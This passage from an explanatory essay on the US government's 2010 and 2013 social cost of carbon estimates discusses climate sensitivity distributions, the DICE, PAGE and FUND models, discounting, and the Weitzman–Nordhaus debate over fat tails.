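Hannart and colleagues were right that halving the uncertainty about f roughly halves the uncertainty about ECS. Roe and Baker had themselves written that the chance of 8 °C or more falls steadily as s shrinks. For the Working Group, this meant that research on clouds could eventually narrow its curve a good deal, but it was no reason to reject the curve. Hannart and colleagues complained only mildly about the normal assumption, calling it "inconvenient" because the resulting curve has no mean, and suggested log-normal, gamma or beta distributions for the feedbacks instead.

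Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another look at climate sensitivity*, attacked the formula itself, a month after the Working Group's document came out. Roe and Baker assumed that f stays the same however much the planet warms. Zaliapin and Ghil objected that this straight-line approximation fails when f is close to 1, which is exactly where the very high values of ECS come from. They added the next term:

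((1 − f) / 0.3) × T + a × T² = 4

Here T is the warming, 4 is roughly the extra heating from doubled CO2 in watts per square metre, and 0.3 is the warming per watt without feedbacks. The number a measures how much the feedbacks weaken as the planet warms. If a is zero, the equation reduces to T = 1.2 / (1 − f). If a is positive, the warming stays finite even at f = 1, where it equals √(4/a). Zaliapin and Ghil showed curves for a = 0.1, 1 and 10, and the skew rapidly disappeared as a grew.

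Roe and Baker had considered this possibility in their 2007 supplement and estimated that the physics of heat radiation and water vapour would lower f by only about 0.01 for 3 °C of warming. Removing the skew, they estimated, would require a drop of about 0.15 per degree. Zaliapin and Ghil replied that the estimate was still linear, because Roe and Baker had replaced T² with T times a constant before solving the equation.

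The climate scientist James Annan, whose studies the IPCC had considered for AR4, thought the criticism was elegant. In a 2010 blog post with the same title, *another look at climate sensitivity*, he added that he was not yet sure how much it mattered, because ECS can still be high if *a* is small.

Roe and Baker made much the same point in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, published in 2011. They collected twelve estimates of a from published model experiments and found values between about −0.06 and 0.06. Four of the twelve were negative, and negative values make the skew worse. Removing the skew would take a positive value almost ten times as large as the largest estimate. They also complained that Zaliapin and Ghil's curves did not pass through the results that climate models typically produce, an f of about 0.65 and an ECS of about 3.5 °C.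 The equation is consistent with this, since with a = 1, ECS cannot exceed 2 °C for any f up to 1.

Roe and Baker had the stronger argument about the shape of the curve. But small values of a still affect the upper end, which is what the Working Group cared about. If a = 0.06 and f is set so that ECS is 3 °C, raising f by 0.2 gives an ECS of 5.1 °C, compared with 6 °C in the straight-line formula, while lowering it by 0.2 gives 2.1 °C instead of 2 °C. The curve is still lopsided, but less than before. With a = −0.06, the same increase in f leads to runaway warming. The 95th percentile of 7.14 °C therefore depends on setting a to zero, and the model experiments don't even establish whether a is positive or negative.

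In *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"* (2011), Zaliapin and Ghil still rejected the straight-line formula for a wide range of temperatures, but they saw a more fundamental problem in the assumption that f follows a normal curve. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal curve. They wrote that nobody had explained why f would be such a sum.

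Roe and Baker do define f as a sum, but it has few terms. The Soden and Held comparison has three: clouds, snow and ice, and water vapour combined with the way temperature changes with height. Their standard deviations are 0.12, 0.02 and 0.04, so clouds account for almost nine-tenths of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The shape of the total distribution therefore depends mostly on the shape of the uncertainty about clouds, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that uncertainty to be normally distributed.

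Roe and Baker's best defence was that their general results did not depend on a normal curve for f, as they had written in 2007, and that their formula fitted a wide variety of published ECS curves well. Zaliapin and Ghil answered that a good fit is not a physical reason for using the formula. They also claimed that a distribution of f skewed towards low values would not produce an upper tail in ECS, but that claim is too strong.

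One alternative that Hannart and colleagues suggested, a log-normal curve for 1 − f, is a counterexample. It skews f towards low values, but ECS still has an upper tail, because ECS is 1.2 divided by 1 − f, and a constant divided by a log-normal quantity is also log-normal. The resulting ECS curve is the Working Group's log-normal candidate. The feedback formula can therefore produce either curve, with a 95th percentile of 7.14 °C if the errors in f are normal and 5.97 °C if those in 1 − f are log-normal.

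## From a distribution of warming to four dollar values

The Working Group ran DICE, PAGE and FUND 10,000 times each under every economic scenario, drawing a new ECS value from the Roe-Baker distribution for each run. Each run produced one estimate of the social cost of carbon.

### One draw, step by step

The steps below follow the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2010). Suppose the computer draws an ECS of 3 °C. The analyst enters a path for population, economic output and emissions, then runs the model twice with that ECS, first without and then with an extra block of emissions in 2010.

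In an example with invented numbers, world output in 2100 is $400 trillion, the planet has warmed by 3 °C, and damage is 0.28 percent of output times the square of the warming. The extra block, a billion tons of CO2, adds 0.0005 °C.

1. Damage in the baseline run: 0.0028 × 3² × $400 trillion = $10.08 trillion
2. Damage in the second run: 0.0028 × 3.0005² × $400 trillion = $10.08336 trillion
3. Difference: $3.36 billion
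4. Present value in 2010 at a discount rate of 3 percent: $3.36 billion / 1.03^90 = $235 million
5. Present value per ton: $235 million / 1 billion = 23.5 cents

The model does this for every year and adds up the results, which gives the SCC for that draw. DICE and FUND count emissions in tons of carbon, so the group also multiplied their results by 12/44 to get a value per ton of CO2.

If the next draw is 5 °C, warming in 2100 might be 3.9 °C and the extra block might add 0.00065 °C. The difference in damage then rises to $5.68 billion, about 1.7 times as much. With a higher ECS, the same emissions cause more warming, and each further fraction of a degree does more harm on a hotter planet because damage grows with the square of the temperature.

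The group ran all three models to 2300. PAGE normally stopped in 2200, DICE in 2595 and FUND in 3000, so part of the difference between their results could have come from their different end dates. The economic scenarios ended in 2100, so officials extended them by two centuries with simple rules. For example, they assumed that population growth would fall steadily to zero by 2200, and that growth in income per person would do the same by 2300.

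### How the three models differ

A more sensitive climate takes longer to reach its full warming. According to the *Technical Update of the Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, 2013), FUND models this by raising temperature more slowly when ECS is high. A high ECS draw therefore adds less to this century's warming in FUND than one might expect.

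The same ECS curve can thus produce different amounts of warming in different models. Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues measured this in *Modeling Uncertainty in Climate Change* (2015) by changing ECS in steps of 1.5 °C in six models, including DICE and FUND, and recording the temperature in 2100. One extra degree of ECS added about 0.4 °C in the least responsive model and close to 1 °C in the most responsive. DICE was among the more responsive models, unlike FUND.

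The models differ even more in their damage functions, the formulas that turn warming into lost income or welfare:

| | DICE | PAGE | FUND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | The world as a whole | 8 | 16 |
| Damage depends on | The square of the warming | The warming raised to an uncertain power between 1 and 3 | The warming, its speed and people's income, with a separate formula for each of eight sectors |
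| Damage slows later economic growth | Yes | No | No |
| Inputs other than ECS | Fixed | Mostly random | Mostly random |

In DICE, damage in one year leaves less money to invest, so the economy is smaller in later years too. This raises the SCC by about 25 percent compared with a version in which output can't change. DICE and PAGE also include an allowance for catastrophes, while FUND has none.

PAGE assumes that, by adapting, rich countries can eventually avoid up to 90 percent of the economic damage from warming above 2 °C, and developing countries can avoid half of theirs. In FUND, people become less vulnerable as they get richer, and extra CO2 helps crops grow. With its default settings, FUND shows a net gain for the world from warming of up to about 3 °C.

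At low levels of warming, the damage in FUND is below PAGE's 5th percentile, while the damage in DICE is about equal to PAGE's 95th. Damage at these levels matters a good deal for the SCC because it comes sooner and is discounted less. At a discount rate of 3 percent, about 55 percent of the SCC in DICE comes from years when warming is 3 °C or less. At 5 percent, the share is about 80 percent.

The group changed none of the damage functions. It called them incomplete and highly uncertain, but said it had no better way to put a price on warming short of starting its own research program.

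### Five scenarios without probabilities

The group took its five economic scenarios from EMF-22, a modelling exercise at Stanford University. Four assume no major new climate policy and are named after the models that produced them. The fifth assumes that countries cut emissions enough to hold greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of CO2, and it averages the output of the same four models.

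| Scenario | CO2 emissions in 2100, billion tons a year | World output in 2100, trillions of 2005 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| IMAGE | 60.1 | 397 |
| MERGE Optimistic | 117.9 | 268 |
| MESSAGE | 42.7 | 335 |
| MiniCAM | 80.5 | 370 |
| 550 average | 12.8 | 338 |

The group considered assigning probabilities to the five economic scenarios, as it had done for ECS, but decided there was too little information to do so rigorously. It gave them equal weight instead.

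Averaging results with equal weights treats those weights as probabilities. Greenstone and colleagues point out that the group in effect gave the 550 scenario a 20 percent chance of occurring. The group also weighted each of the three models at one-third, though nobody had tested whether they were equally good.

The group kept the results for each discount rate separate. The central rate, 3 percent, is close to the return on US government bonds after tax and inflation, which the group put at 2.7 percent. The 5 percent rate is roughly the after-tax return on shares, and it suits investments that pay off most when the economy is doing well. The group added 2.5 percent because future interest rates are uncertain, which lowers the effective rate over long periods.

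### Pooling the results

Three models, five scenarios and three discount rates give 45 separate distributions of the SCC, each with 10,000 values. The group thought this was "clearly too many" for a regulatory analysis. For each discount rate it combined the 15 distributions into one pool of 150,000 values, which left three pools. It then took the average of each pool, plus the 95th percentile of the pool for 3 percent. These are the results for a ton emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars:

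| Discount rate | Statistic | SCC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Average | $5 |
| 3 percent | Average | $21 |
| 2.5 percent | Average | $35 |
| 3 percent | 95th percentile | $65 |

The average of $21 is higher than most of the draws. In the 3 percent pool, Greenstone and colleagues report a median of $14 and a 75th percentile of $28. The 5th percentile is −$9, meaning that in those runs an extra ton of CO2 produces a net benefit for the world.

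The group included the $65 value to show that the damage could be much higher than expected, for instance because the climate is more sensitive than in the average draw. It is the 95th percentile of the SCC, not the SCC at the 95th percentile of ECS. A draw can exceed $65 because ECS is high, because the damage function drawn in PAGE is steep, or both. Judging by the percentiles the group published for each model, most of the draws above $65 come from PAGE.

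Suppose a rule prevents ten million tons of emissions in 2010. At the four values, the benefit is $50 million, $210 million, $350 million and $650 million. If the rule costs $300 million and has no other benefits, its cost exceeds its benefit at the first two values but not at the last two. The group told agencies to consider the full range, but it didn't say how to decide when the four values lead to different conclusions.

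The SCC is higher for later years. Ten million tons avoided in 2020 are worth $263 million at that year's central value of $26.30 a ton. Discounted back to 2010 at the same 3 percent, this comes to $196 million.

### Which inputs cause the spread

Here are the average SCC values for 2010 at a discount rate of 3 percent, before pooling:

| Scenario | DICE | PAGE | FUND |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGE | $35.80 | $39.50 | $8.20 |
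| MERGE Optimistic | $22.00 | $22.30 | $8.00 |
| MESSAGE | $29.80 | $30.30 | $3.60 |
| MiniCAM | $28.80 | $31.80 | $10.20 |
| 550 average | $24.90 | $25.40 | −$0.20 |
| Average of the five | $28.30 | $29.90 | $6.00 |

The central value of $21 lies between two groups of results and is not close to either. Without FUND it would have been $29. Steven Rose of the Electric Power Research Institute, who led an examination of the three models, also found the official values hard to interpret because they combine so many models, scenarios, regions and kinds of damage (*Understanding the Social Cost of Carbon*, abstract of a talk for the United States Energy Association).

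In DICE and PAGE, the scenario with the highest emissions, MERGE Optimistic, gives the lowest SCC. This is because it is also the poorest of the five scenarios in 2100, and both models calculate damage as a share of output, so the same percentage loss amounts to fewer dollars.

The table doesn't show the effect of ECS, because each figure is an average over the whole curve. DICE makes it possible to separate it out. Every other input in DICE is a fixed number, so within one scenario and discount rate, all the variation comes from ECS. If a higher ECS always raises the SCC, as DICE's damage function suggests, then the 5th percentile of the SCC corresponds to the 5th percentile of ECS, and likewise for the others. Averaging the group's published percentiles over the five scenarios gives:

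| ECS, °C | 1.72 | 1.91 | 3.00 | 5.86 | 7.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCC in DICE at 5 percent | $4 | $5 | $8 | $14 | $16 |
| SCC in DICE at 3 percent | $12 | $14 | $25 | $49 | $56 |
| SCC in DICE at 2.5 percent | $16 | $19 | $37 | $75 | $87 |

In DICE, the SCC is roughly proportional to ECS up to about 6 °C and grows a little more slowly above that. At a 3 percent discount rate, the average SCC over the ECS distribution is $28, compared with $25 for an ECS of exactly 3 °C.

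This allows a rough comparison of the main sources of spread. Except in the first row, the discount rate is 3 percent.

| What changes | Lowest SCC | Highest SCC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate, from 5 to 2.5 percent | $5 | $35 | 7.5 |
| Model, from FUND to PAGE | $6 | $30 | 5.0 |
| ECS in DICE, from the 5th to the 95th percentile | $12 | $56 | 4.8 |
| Scenario, from 550 average to IMAGE | $17 | $28 | 1.7 |

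Greenstone and colleagues likewise found that the discount rate mattered most and the scenarios least. But the rows aren't strictly comparable, because the ECS row covers 90 percent of a probability distribution, while the others compare a few options that officials selected.

The scenarios probably matter more than they appear to, because income per person grows by about 1.5 to 2 percent a year until 2100 in all of them. Experts on economic growth surveyed by Gillingham and colleagues considered much faster and much slower growth plausible. The combined answers of the 11 who replied in full had a mean of 2.29 percent a year and a standard deviation of 1.15 percentage points.

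Gillingham and colleagues also concluded that uncertainty about inputs matters more than differences between models for most results. This doesn't contradict the table, because they varied population and productivity growth as well as ECS. Their ECS distribution was also much narrower than the Working Group's, with a standard deviation of 0.84 °C compared with 1.6 °C.

PAGE has almost the same average as DICE but a very different distribution. At a 3 percent discount rate, its median is about $12 and its 95th percentile is about $112 (both averaged over the scenarios). Its damage function is also random, so a high ECS sometimes coincides with steep damage, and those few draws pull up the average.

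### The 2013 update

In May 2013 the group repeated the calculation with newer versions of the three models. It kept the ECS curve, the scenarios, the discount rates and the equal weights. The values for a ton emitted in 2020 still rose by half or more, in 2007 dollars:

| | 5 percent, average | 3 percent, average | 2.5 percent, average | 3 percent, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 estimates | $7 | $26 | $42 | $81 |
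| 2013 estimates | $12 | $43 | $64 | $128 |

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon lists what the modellers had changed:

- In DICE, the ocean absorbs less carbon. The upper ocean now takes up 12 percent of the carbon in the air every decade, down from 18.9 percent, so more of each ton stays in the air and warms the planet. Nordhaus also added damage from rising seas, but his new damage function as a whole slightly lowered the SCC.
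- In FUND, a warmer world saves less on heating. The old formula allowed these savings to grow without limit in some runs, and the new one caps them at twice the savings from 1 °C of warming. This accounts for a significant part of FUND's increase. Temperatures also respond faster than before when ECS is high.
- In PAGE, people adapt less and more slowly. Hope estimated that this alone raised the SCC by about 30 percent. He also made abrupt climate disasters more likely and more costly.

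At a 3 percent discount rate, the new averages for 2020 were $71 in PAGE, $38 in DICE and $19 in FUND. If each model's old value for 2010 had grown at the same rate as the pooled average, the old figures for 2020 would have been about $37, $35 and $7. By this rough estimate, about two-thirds of the increase in the central value came from PAGE.

The update also tested the ECS curve by accident, because someone had left FUND on its default setting in the May runs. That default was a gamma curve with about the same mean as the Roe-Baker curve but a thinner upper tail. The group corrected this in November 2013, along with an error in FUND's code for land lost to the sea. The two corrections generally changed the official values by a dollar or less.

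They could have partly cancelled out. FUND also has only a third of the weight and responds weakly to ECS. The same mistake in DICE or PAGE would probably have mattered more. Even so, in 2013 the new assumptions about damage, adaptation and the carbon cycle added $17 to the central value for 2020, while replacing the ECS curve in one of the three models made almost no difference.

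## How the upper tail affects the result

How much the upper tail affects the result depends on how steeply damage rises with temperature, how soon the warming arrives and how much people dislike risk. Running FUND with the wrong ECS curve in 2013 barely changed the official values, which suggests that the tail mattered little there. That is compatible with the argument, made by some economists since 2009, that the tail could outweigh everything else in the calculation, including the discount rate.

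### Why the average depends on the tail

Suppose ECS is equally likely to be 2 or 4 °C, so the mean is 3 °C. If damage rises with the square of the temperature, the average damage is (4 + 16) / 2 = 10 units, compared with 9 units at exactly 3 °C. If ECS is equally likely to be 1 or 5 °C, the mean is still 3 °C, but the average damage is 13 units. If damage instead rises with the cube of the temperature, the average for 1 and 5 °C is 63 units, compared with 27 at exactly 3 °C.

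The next table applies this to two of the Working Group's candidate curves, both cut off at 10 °C. It assumes the planet has warmed fully and uses the earlier fitted values for the Roe-Baker curve (mean feedback factor 0.62, standard deviation 0.184). Damage at an ECS of exactly 3 °C counts as 1.

| Damage rises with | Average damage, Roe-Baker | Average damage, log-normal | Share of the Roe-Baker average from the top 5 percent of draws |
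|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature | 1.17 | 1.09 | 12 percent |
| Its square | 1.67 | 1.39 | 23 percent |
| Its cube | 2.9 | 2.1 | 38 percent |

Both curves fit the IPCC's "likely" range equally well, but if damage rises with the cube of warming, choosing Roe-Baker over the log-normal raises average damage by about 40 percent. DICE uses an exponent of 2 instead of 3, and PAGE draws one between 1 and 3.

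### What the 10 °C limit does

Without an upper limit, the mean of the Roe-Baker curve is infinite, because its density falls only as about 1/T². If damage rises with the square of the temperature, average damage depends even more on the limit, because T² × 1/T² is constant and each further degree therefore adds about as much to the average as the one before.

Moving the limit while keeping the fitted feedback values gives these results:

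| Highest ECS allowed, °C | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ECS, °C | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Average damage with the square, relative to 3 °C | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.1 |

The mean rises slowly, but average damage more than triples. Some upper limit on ECS is reasonable, since no climate scientist would defend a value of 100 °C, but the IPCC never specified one.

The limit also removes more probability from this curve than it would from most interpretations of the evidence. If the group had dropped the limit and refitted the curve to its other two constraints, about 5 percent of the probability would lie above 10 °C, and the 95th percentile would be about 9.8 °C. By comparison, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman pooled 22 studies cited in AR4 and roughly estimated a 1 percent probability above 10 °C.

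Even if ECS has an infinite mean, the expected economic loss is finite, because the world can't lose more than all of its output. But the expected loss of welfare can still be infinite, because economists usually measure welfare by a formula in which losing the last of one's income is far worse than losing the first part.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, set out what he called the dismal theorem. It concerns any disaster whose scale people have to estimate from limited experience. His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away, and the argument goes like this:

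1. An extra dollar is worth more to the poor than to the rich. If C is consumption, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/C^η. Weitzman takes η = 2 as plausible, so halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable.
2. Future consumption, after subtracting climate damage, is uncertain. Its logarithm follows some probability curve, for example a normal one, with a spread s.
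3. Nobody knows s. People estimate it from n observations, starting from a prior proportional to 1/s^k, which favours no particular scale.
4. Because s could be large, the final forecast is an average over many curves, some of them very wide. An average of normal curves with different spreads has fatter tails than any one of them. Here it is a Student-t curve, whose density falls only as a power of the distance from the middle, with exponent n + k.
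5. Take the amount of consumption a person would give up today for one sure unit in the future. To find it, one averages the value of an extra dollar over all possible futures. Far into the bad tail, the probability falls as a power while the value of a dollar grows exponentially. The exponential wins, so the average is infinite.

More data raises n, but the conclusion holds for any finite n. Weitzman's conclusion depends on three main assumptions: consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, people are risk-averse at every level of consumption, however low, and no prior knowledge rules out a very large s.

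He made the result finite by putting a floor under consumption, and he didn't claim that anyone would pay an infinite amount. The floor depends on λ, the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own ruin. The equivalent for an individual is the value of a statistical life, which he put at roughly 100 times consumption per person. With η = 2, a λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption, and a λ of 1,000 puts it at 0.1 percent. The formal theorem is that the price of a sure unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does.

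His welfare formula makes the consequence easy to calculate. If a catastrophe that would end civilisation has probability p and η is 2, the share of consumption worth paying to remove the risk is:

share = λp / (1 + λp)

| | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 percent | 33 percent | 83 percent | 98 percent |
| p = 0.05 percent | 5 percent | 33 percent | 83 percent |

Weitzman himself gives the 83 percent figure for the first row, before any discounting. Economists might agree on η and on the discount rate, but no one can defend a value for either λ or p to within a factor of ten. He considered this the real lesson of the theorem. Cutting off the probability curve removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the curve is cut.

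To get a sense of p for the climate, Weitzman started from the pooled studies, which gave about a 5 percent chance of an ECS above 7 °C and 1 percent above 10 °C. The usual definition of ECS leaves out the carbon dioxide and methane that warming could release from thawing soils, so he added 0.067 to the feedback factor, citing work by Torn and Harte. For an ECS of 7 °C, this raises the feedback factor from 0.828 to 0.895 and the warming to 11.5 °C. The same adjustment raises 10 °C to 22.6 °C. He rounded these to a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C, about two centuries after a doubling of greenhouse gases.

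He rightly called the numbers "wildly uncertain". The dispute between Roe and Baker and their critics shows that adding a constant to the feedback factor has its largest effect where the straight-line formula is least reliable.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who built DICE, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of probability curve matters but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) develops this reply by distinguishing weak from strong tail dominance. Under weak tail dominance, rare events affect the answer a lot, but the answer approaches a fixed value as one includes rarer events. Under strong tail dominance, it never does.

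His example is a building code for earthquakes. Planners might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year, and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They then include earthquakes with a 0.1 percent chance, then 0.01 percent, and so on. If the safe distance levels off, they can stop adding rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no best distance exists, and this is the situation the dismal theorem describes.

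Nordhaus used a simple case to show that a fat tail alone isn't enough to cause this. Suppose the probability density of consumption C near zero is proportional to C^k, where k is a new parameter and a low k means a fat tail. Then expected welfare is finite if η < k + 2, and the expected value of an extra dollar is finite if η < k + 1. Both are finite when η = 2 and k = 1.5, but neither is when η = 3.5 and k = 1.

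Weitzman's result doesn't depend on η in this way because he applied the power law to the logarithm of consumption, a difference Nordhaus points out. In Nordhaus's case with k = 1.5, consumption is 100,000 times less likely to fall below 0.01 percent of today's level than below 1 percent, whereas in Weitzman's, with n + k = 10, it is only about 500 times less likely.

Nordhaus also objected to how the welfare formula treats consumption near zero. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend the money even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^20. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Weitzman's floor on consumption avoids this absurd conclusion, but the result then depends critically on λ.

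Another objection is that the theorem gives the value of a sure unit of future consumption, while a regulator needs to know how much a particular measure reduces the damage. If no available measure could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect spending, however terrible they are. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon also cites an argument by Summers and Zeckhauser that uncertainty about damage can increase the value of waiting to learn more before acting.

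Nordhaus concluded that past climates set a secure, though fairly high, upper limit on climate sensitivity. Two databases of economic disasters suggested that falls in consumption do not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. This evidence is useful but can't settle the matter, since no economy in the historical record went through 10 °C of warming. Weitzman had already written that even if physics capped the warming, nobody knows how much damage would occur near the cap.

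Weitzman responded to Nordhaus's criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009), and two years later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011). That seems the right way to read the exchange, because Nordhaus showed that infinite results need special assumptions, but many of the finite results still depend on a limit that somebody has to choose.

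The theorem could not have affected the official SCC. The Working Group's curve had an upper limit, so it had a thin tail by Weitzman's definition. The Working Group also discounted damage at fixed rates, so a dollar lost in a given year counted the same whether the society losing it was ruined or rich.

### Damage at high temperatures

A high ECS raises the SCC only if the damage function gives large losses at high temperatures. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon warned about these high-temperature estimates because modellers had typically estimated damage at moderate warming, 2.5 °C in the case of DICE, and extrapolated to higher temperatures by assuming that damage grows as a power of temperature.

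Weitzman called such extensions "extremely casual". Almost any formula can match an assumed loss at 2 or 3 °C, he argued, and economists used the square because they were familiar with it from other work. He compared two formulas for the share of output that remains after warming of T degrees:

Common form: 1 / (1 + γT²)

Weitzman's alternative: exp(−γT²)

With γ = 0.0028, the losses are:

| Warming, °C | 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
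|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common form | 2.5 percent | 22 percent | 53 percent | 72 percent |
| Weitzman's alternative | 2.5 percent | 24 percent | 67 percent | 92 percent |

His alternative changes little below 10 °C, so it would hardly affect a calculation that stops there. A higher power has an effect at much lower temperatures. If one formula uses the square of warming and another uses the cube, and both give a loss of 1.75 percent at 2.5 °C, they give losses of 7 and 14 percent at 5 °C. No one has observed a world 5 °C warmer, so the modeller can't use data to choose between them.

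Weitzman's criticism applies less fully to PAGE, whose random power reflects some of this uncertainty. DICE and PAGE also both allow for catastrophes. Nordhaus added an average loss from catastrophe to DICE, based on a survey of experts. In PAGE, the chance of a catastrophe starts to rise once warming passes an uncertain threshold. Both allowances still depend on judgement about conditions that nobody has experienced.

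Newbold and Daigneault tested both parts of the problem in 2009 with a simplified integrated assessment model. According to the Working Group, they confirmed that catastrophic risk could add a large premium to the benefits of cutting emissions. Those benefits were highly sensitive to the shape of the ECS curve and to the damage function at high temperatures. This supports Weitzman's practical concern even if expected losses are finite.

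### Late warming and discounting

A good argument against giving the tail much weight in the SCC is that a planet with a very high ECS takes centuries to reach its full temperature, and by then discounting has reduced the present value of the damage to almost nothing. At a discount rate of 3 percent, $100 of damage in 2300 is worth about 2 cents in 2010, and at 2.5 percent about 8 cents.

If all the warming came at once and damage rose with its square, the SCC at an ECS of 7.14 °C would be (7.14 / 3)² = 5.7 times the SCC at 3 °C. In the Working Group's DICE runs, the ratio is about 2.0 at a discount rate of 5 percent, 2.2 at 3 percent and 2.4 at 2.5 percent. Slow warming and discounting probably account for most of the difference between 5.7 and these ratios.

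Weitzman accepted that the highest temperatures would arrive late. He argued that a longer delay lowers the present cost of a catastrophe but a larger λ raises it, and that nobody knows how large λ should be. Neither effect is always larger. To see the effect of delay, we can discount λp over 200 years in the earlier formula, assuming that consumption doesn't grow. For a 0.5 percent chance of ruin and a λ of 1,000, the amount worth paying falls from 83 percent of consumption without discounting to 41 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, and to just over 1 percent at 3 percent.

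The argument from late warming works well at the discount rates the Working Group used, but much less well at very low ones. Weitzman had hoped to show that the dispute over discounting mattered less than the tail. In this example, however, the tail matters a great deal at 1 percent and very little at 3 percent, so the discount rate remains just as important.

### What people would pay to avoid the risk

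The Working Group's central value is an average of dollar losses, which doesn't account for how people feel about risk. Most people buy insurance even though it costs more than the average loss it covers. The extra amount is a risk premium. Adding it to the average loss gives the certainty equivalent, the sure payment people would consider as bad as facing the risk.

Take two invented futures. In one, with a 95 percent chance, average consumption is $100 a day and an extra ton of CO2 does $10 of damage. In the other, consumption is $25 a day and the ton does $100 of damage. The average damage is $14.50. With η = 2, a dollar is worth 16 times as much in the poor future, so the sure payment is:

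(0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × 16 × $100) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 16) = $51

The premium depends on the damage being worst when people are poor. If consumption in the bad future were $400 a day instead, the same formula would give about $10, which is less than the average. This could happen if fast economic growth caused both the wealth and the emissions. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon discussed both possibilities when it chose discount rates, and thought it quite plausible that high damage would coincide with a strong economy.

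Two studies reached different conclusions about the size of the premium. In 2009, the economist Robert Pindyck used a simplified model with an uncertain damage coefficient and a gamma curve, skewed towards high values, for ECS. The Working Group reports that he found only a modest premium in most cases. That isn't strong evidence against Weitzman, because a gamma curve has a thin tail by Weitzman's definition, but it does suggest that a skewed curve alone won't produce a large premium.

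EPA economists Newbold, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) found a much larger effect in *The "Social Cost of Carbon" Made Simple*. They built a small model of the climate and the world economy that non-specialists could follow. They defined the certainty-equivalent SCC as the fall in total consumption that would lower expected welfare by as much as one more ton of emissions. They also ran the model many times with random inputs, calculating the SCC in each run as if those inputs were certain. The certainty-equivalent SCC was at the 97th percentile of the results from these runs.

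The Working Group's central value of $21 lies between the median and the 75th percentile of its own pool, and even its high value of $65 is only the 95th percentile. The 97th percentile can't be applied directly to that pool, because the models and inputs differ, and the EPA paper describes its results as provisional. But two of the paper's five authors, Kopits and Wolverton, had taken part in the official process, so people involved in it knew that an average could understate the cost of risk.

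Newbold and colleagues also pointed out how precise the published figures looked. Recent central estimates from DICE, FUND and PAGE were $7.70, $5.20 and $5.10 a ton. Yet the PAGE study behind the last figure gave a 90 percent range of $1.10 to $15, and Tol's survey of the whole literature had a median of $12, a mean of $43 and a 95th percentile of $150. The three central estimates were much closer together than the underlying knowledge justified. The economists offered their small model as a complement to the larger ones, to make the assumptions easier to inspect. It helps readers see what drives a result, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about extreme warming.

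### How much the choice of curve changes the SCC

A rough calculation shows what the Working Group's other three candidate curves would have done to the results in DICE. The average SCC in DICE is approximately proportional to the mean of ECS, and the 95th percentile follows from the relation between ECS and the SCC in the published runs. At a discount rate of 3 percent, for a ton emitted in 2010:

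| ECS curve | Average SCC in DICE | 95th percentile in DICE |
|---|---|---|
| Roe-Baker | $28 | $56 |
| Log-normal | about $27 | about $50 |
| Gamma | about $26 | about $47 |
| Weibull | about $25 | about $43 |

The choice of curve therefore accounts for up to $3 of the average and $13 of the 95th percentile. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 °C would add at most about $3 to the average by the same rule. These amounts are small compared with the effect of the discount rate.

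The effects are small partly because damage in DICE rises with the square of the temperature, its simulated warming is slow, and it leaves out risk aversion when the discount rate is fixed. With steeper damage, a lower discount rate or a premium for risk, the IPCC's silence about the upper end would have changed the estimate far more, in either direction. PAGE probably depends on the tail more than DICE does, but its published percentiles mix the effect of ECS with that of its random damage function.

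## What happened when the IPCC changed its range in 2013

In September 2013 the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report (AR5) lowered the bottom of the likely range for ECS from 2 to 1.5 °C and left the top at 4.5 °C. That restored the range Charney's panel had published in 1979. The IPCC also declined to give a best estimate, although it had given one of 3 °C six years earlier.

AR5 made three statements about ECS:

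- It is likely between 1.5 and 4.5 °C.
- It is extremely unlikely to be below 1 °C, which means a probability of less than 5 percent.
- It is very unlikely to be above 6 °C, which means less than 10 percent.

The limit at 6 °C was new, since AR4 had set no limit above 4.5 °C. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, in its *Response to Comments* (2015), attributed the new assessment to better understanding, longer temperature records for the air and oceans, and new estimates of the forces acting on the climate. Several recent studies of observed warming put ECS near 2 °C, while the average estimate from the large climate models was still a little over 3 °C. The IPCC said in a footnote to its summary for policymakers that it could give no best estimate because the studies and lines of evidence disagreed.

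### Fitting a curve without a best estimate

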